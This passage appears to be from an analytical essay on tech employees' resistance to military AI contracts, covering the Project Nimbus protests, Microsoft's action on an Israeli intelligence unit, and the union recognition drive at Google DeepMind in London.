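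Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but employees can't find out whether he did. His influence also depends partly on whether he would resign if overruled. Managers have little reason to give way to an executive who will stay whatever they decide, so the argument for staying to influence decisions from inside is strongest for people who are prepared to leave. Some of Hassabis's employees have tried to unionise to gain influence that doesn't depend on him.

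### Has defence work become respectable?

Technology companies now act as if it has. Google pursued a Pentagon contract quietly in 2018, but in 2026 it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point to Google's publicly announced collaboration on generative AI with Lockheed Martin, one of the world's largest weapons manufacturers. They also describe Helsing, a German start-up that makes AI-enabled drones. Its chief scientist formerly helped run Facebook's AI research laboratory. Its researchers have co-written papers at major AI conferences, so working for a drone manufacturer evidently doesn't exclude someone from them.

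The industry's attitude toward military work has changed less than Google's own shift suggests. Part of the apparent change is Google rejoining its competitors. *Big tech and startups are hungry for defense contracts* (Axios, November 2018) suggested that Google's hesitation might be "an anomaly rather than an omen", because other companies were flocking to show their products to military officials.

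Announcements like these show that employers expect less trouble from customers and staff, but not whether engineers have become more willing to do the work. Defence companies could be hiring more people simply because they have more money. Most NATO members have agreed to raise military spending to 5% of national income by 2035, and Canada plans to increase its spending on defence research by 85%. Layoffs at civilian technology companies could also push people towards defence jobs they would once have declined.

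Recruitment figures could help show whether stigma has faded since 2022 or defence employers are merely richer. If stigma has faded, these employers should receive more applications for each post, and the extra pay they offer for the same skills should shrink. If they are merely richer, that extra pay should hold steady or grow as they hire.

Japanese universities' applications for defence ministry grants are still the clearest numerical evidence of changing behaviour since 2022, but professors who accept a grant for basic research have not necessarily become willing to build a weapon.

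## Workplace protest and the union drive at Google DeepMind

By 2024 some employees at Google and Microsoft had decided that letters were not enough and began to disrupt their employers' offices and public events. A group at Google DeepMind in London later chose a slower method and tried to win recognition for a union.

### The sit-ins over Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. Workers at both companies campaigned against it under the name No Tech for Apartheid, and the war in Gaza brought them more support. On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied part of the company's New York office and the California office of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business. They stayed for hours, until police arrested nine people.

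Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week. The organisers put the total at about 50 and said some of them had only been watching. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption.

Google kept the contract. It may have had little choice, since Israeli officials said in 2021 that the terms barred Google and Amazon from cutting off services because of a boycott. A company that has accepted such a clause would have to break the contract to satisfy protesters, so a campaign has a much better chance before the company signs.

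The dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, that Google had punished them for protected collective action. No ruling seems to have become public. The board would have to decide whether a protest about a customer concerns working conditions, and whether the workers lost protection by occupying an executive's office. In 1939 the US Supreme Court held that a company could dismiss workers who had seized its factory, but the board has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises.

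The dismissals showed other Google employees that they could lose their jobs for disruptive protests, but quieter protests continued. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to stop working with armed forces, according to Time magazine.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli intelligence unit

The campaign at Microsoft was called No Azure for Apartheid, after the company's cloud service. One of its leaders was Hossam Nasr, the engineer who had worked on Azure without knowing that the Israeli military used it. Microsoft dismissed him and a colleague in October 2024 after they held a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. In April 2025 two employees interrupted the company's 50th-anniversary celebrations and lost their jobs too. The next month, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that Israel had used the company's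 technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Within ten days, Microsoft ordered a second review. Protesters camped at its headquarters, and on 26 August some of them entered the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees that week. On 25 September, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

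The journalists probably had the most influence on the timing. Staff had been protesting for over a year without getting any service withdrawn, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article appeared. Smith credited The Guardian's reporting and said the company's privacy commitments had stopped it from looking at the customer's data itself. But the journalists had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company, so some employees helped by supplying information, whether or not they were the ones protesting. The protests also made it harder for Microsoft to end the second review as quietly as the first.

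Investors probably mattered less. More than 60 shareholders had asked Microsoft to report on how it checks whether customers misuse its technology, but their shares were worth about $80 million, or roughly 0.002% of the company. They could embarrass the board, but they held far too few shares to outvote it.

Microsoft's existing ban on customers using its services for mass surveillance of civilians helped the campaign, because Smith could present the decision as enforcing that ban. A supplier that has accepted an "any lawful use" clause can no longer justify such a decision this way.

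The campaigners had wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but Microsoft kept most of it. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. So although Microsoft's contracts changed, the unit probably lost little capability.

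### How the DeepMind drive began

The DeepMind drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. That spring, about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Edition's *DeepMind team in London seeks to unionise over AI concerns*.

Google's British staff already had a union campaign over more ordinary workplace issues. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay, performance reviews and grievance procedures. Unite and the CWU took a case about Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). In May 2026, a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

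In spring 2026, 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted were in favour of seeking recognition. Only members could be counted in that figure, and people who have already joined a union can be expected to want it recognised. The union hasn't said how many members voted. Even if all 300 people from the previous year had joined and voted, the 98% in favour would be less than a third of the staff the union hoped to represent.

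On 5 May the CWU and Unite asked Google to recognise them jointly. In their letter, the unions gave management ten working days to agree or accept mediation, and said they hoped the legal procedure would "not prove necessary", Computer Weekly reports.

The organisers wanted Google to restore its ban on weapons and surveillance work. Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) adds demands for an independent ethics body and a "right of moral refusal" for employees who object to a project. A DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* also wanted to negotiate over military contracts and get assurances about redundancies caused by automation. Such assurances could attract colleagues who don't mind military work but worry that AI will take their jobs.

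A promise to keep Google's AI out of weapons would not satisfy some of the organisers. One employee, quoted by The Verge Today, argued that even administrative use by the Israeli military made what the employee called genocide "cheaper, faster, and more efficient". By that standard, a payroll system could be as objectionable as a targeting system. Most of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 objected only to work much more directly tied to weapons, so the organisers may find it easier to unite colleagues around a right to refuse than around ending every contract.

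### Refusal, talks and the application for a ballot

Google refused voluntary recognition in a letter on 19 May and announced its decision the next day. It offered to meet the unions through Acas, a public conciliation service. The CWU welcomed the offer as the start of recognition talks, but Google called it "a standard next step", according to Newswav's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*.

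According to Reuters, the offer opened 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend, and the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee if the talks failed. The unions did not apply until 12 November, almost six months later. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind says it acted in good faith throughout.

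Shortly before the CWU and Unite made their DeepMind application, a third union, Prospect, gained access to staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to let Prospect recruit at its British offices, including the one in London's King's Cross, under unions' new right of access. Prospect's recruiters might get more people used to the idea of joining a union, or they might draw away members whom the CWU and Unite need.

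The ballot is not yet certain. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would be voting soon, but the committee must first accept the application to start the process. The company and unions must then agree on the bargaining unit or let the committee define it.

Reports also differ on how many people would be in the unit. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, puts it at roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. The boundary could affect the result, because if the unit grew to include 200 people whom the organisers had never met, the unions would have to persuade many of them in the weeks before the vote. In the year to March 2026, the Central Arbitration Committee had to define the unit in 13 cases and accepted the union's proposal in nine, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2025-26*.

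The process can be slow even in a small workplace. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025. The union and Apple disagreed about the bargaining unit and then about the union's access to staff, so staff didn't vote until March 2026. The committee withheld the result for another two months while it considered and rejected a complaint that Apple had used unfair practices. DeepMind's organisers expect a ballot in "the coming months", but a determined employer could delay it.

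### Whether the union can win

Two British ballots in 2026 give the DeepMind organisers reason to worry. At the Apple shop, all 88 eligible workers voted, and the union lost by 71 to 17 (Central Arbitration Committee, *Recognition Decision*, 2026). At Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voting opened on the day the DeepMind unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. There, 1,544 employees voted, 93.2% of those eligible (Kerr, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, 2026), and they rejected the union by 75.3% to 24.7% (Inquisitr, *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition*, 2026).

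Turnout matters because many people who don't care for a union might not vote. The two organisers who spoke to Steinhorn hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote, with most of them in favour. The union needs 301 votes if exactly half the staff vote, and about 560 if turnout matches Rockstar's. The 300 or so people who wanted to unionise in 2025 would win only if fewer than 300 colleagues voted against them.

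Neither result is a very good guide to DeepMind. Rockstar's staff voted as the company released a game that many of them had spent years making, and the union was offering to negotiate on matters such as pay, overtime and pensions. DeepMind's organisers are appealing mainly to conscience. That could attract well-paid researchers who see no need for a union to negotiate their salaries. It could also put off colleagues who would like help with pay but support Google's work for the military, or don't want their union to campaign about Gaza.

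Some DeepMind staff oppose the union. Company spokesperson Tom Hewett said DeepMind had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". The opponents have been much less public than the organisers. Some may believe, as Rockstar's management does, that direct relationships between staff and managers work better. A researcher with offers from rival laboratories can already bargain for herself and may not want a union to do so. Recognition would also cover everyone in the bargaining unit, including people who voted against the union and disagree with its position on military contracts.

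The company says it respects employees' right to choose and values talking to them directly. According to the organisers, managers first argued that unions were undemocratic, even though the process ends in a secret ballot. They now argue that the law would let a union negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. Steinhorn spoke only to union supporters, so managers might describe these exchanges differently.

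### What recognition would give staff

The managers' legal argument is largely right. In a statement reported by Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), Google said it had refused to bargain with the unions over "pay, hours and holiday". The law prescribes these three subjects for bargaining, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on the same three. The organisers also intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, but Google could refuse to discuss that demand.

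Recognition would still help the organisers in other ways. A recognised union can ask for information it needs for bargaining, and its representatives get paid time off for their duties. The employer must also consult it before making 20 or more people redundant at one establishment, which would partly meet the demand about automation. Staff afraid to raise a military contract with their manager could ask a representative to raise it for them.

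The union could also accept less on one subject to gain something on another. Suppose it is entitled to negotiate pay and most members would accept a 4% rise. It could offer to settle for 3% if Google lets engineers decline military projects. On an average salary of £150,000, the difference would be £1,500 a year for each person, or £1.8 million across 1,200 staff. Google might decide that this saving justifies granting a right that few people will use. But every member would give up money for a benefit that matters only to some of them, and members who want to do military work would probably vote against the deal.

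A union victory in London would not bind Google elsewhere. DeepMind has about a dozen other offices in North America and Europe, and managers could move a contested project to one of them. Google could therefore keep its military contracts even if London staff won the right to refuse such projects.

Sofia Liguori, who had been part of the union drive, may already have won a concession from DeepMind without bargaining. Biddle emphasises that she left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. She told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to work at DeepMind, and Steinhorn reports that she felt too ashamed to stay. When she left, she published an employment contract that barred researchers for life from making negative remarks about DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses, including in existing contracts.

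Hirschman worried that people who leave an organisation deprive it of its best critics. The union lost an organiser when Liguori resigned, but she could then speak in public, and employees who stayed think the bad publicity made managers more cautious about fighting the union. Her complaint drew attention partly because it came with a document that journalists could quote, so even ten more resignations without new information would probably draw less.

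### How a research strike might work

The organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Google's Gemini models, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. Liguori argues that AI companies are vulnerable to strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance, though she doesn't think one is close.

British unions don't need recognition to strike, so the CWU could call a strike even if it lost the recognition ballot, provided it had a lawful trade dispute and the members it wanted to call out voted for action. Managers could use the required ten days' notice to move urgent work to California or finish it early.

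Staff could either stop work completely or keep working on everything except Gemini. British employers can generally refuse to accept partial work and withhold all of a worker's pay, so an engineer who spent the day on climate research instead of Gemini might earn no more than a colleague who stopped work completely.

A small strike could be more effective than a large one. British unions sometimes call out only the few workers whose absence does the most damage, and support them with money from the other members. At DeepMind these might be the people who keep a large training run going. If they stopped work, thousands of expensive chips could sit idle or waste days on a run that nobody had corrected. A two-week strike by researchers on year-long projects might have no visible effect, because they could catch up afterwards.

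The strike would mostly damage Google's commercial business. Rival laboratories release new models every few months, so Google could lose customers if Gemini were delayed even briefly, while the Pentagon could keep using the version it already had. The strike is meant to work this way, because managers might give up a military contract to protect a much larger civilian business. But it would also hurt colleagues who care about Gemini's success and who may own Google shares.

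DeepMind's staff have more leverage than most strikers. Steinhorn's interviewees describe them as scarce and hard to replace, and say that the human resources team worries a lot about losing people. New recruits take time to train, and the models they learn on may be out of date before they finish. The organisers think they need to act soon, before companies can claim that AI is able to replace the researchers.

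### Why so few technology workers belong to unions

In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical occupations belong to unions, compared with about 10% of all workers, according to official figures Steinhorn cites. One reason is that these jobs tend to pay well and often come with shares or stock options, a practice Steinhorn traces to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. Engineers who own shares gain when profits rise, so they may see less conflict between their interests and their employer's.

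Technology workers have also found it easy to leave. Someone who can get a better job within a month has little reason to spend two years organising her colleagues. This helps explain why objections to military work have often taken the form of letters and resignations. Unions should therefore become more attractive when jobs are scarce, and Steinhorn reports growing interest in them at Meta, Google and Microsoft amid layoffs and closer monitoring of staff.

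This is consistent with who has won a union contract at Google. *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*, from the American union CWA, reports that workers on the Google Help team, employed by the contractor Accenture, secured one in December 2024. They wanted a say in their benefits and conditions. Contractors usually have less pay and security than Google's own engineers, so they have more to gain from ordinary bargaining, but they also have less power over what Google builds.

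Steinhorn reports that Google hasn't laid anyone off at DeepMind in years, so researchers there have less of the insecurity that attracts other technology workers to unions. They have a lot of power to disrupt Google's business but less material reason to organise, so the drive depends heavily on how many of them object to military work and think a union is the right way to stop it.

The organisers hope that British staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them. One told Steinhorn that American colleagues seem more worried about AI destroying humanity than about military contracts, but that this fear could lead to a separate union movement. The same organiser thought Anthropic's employees were unusually devoted to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, although some are interested in organising because they worry about who would control the company.
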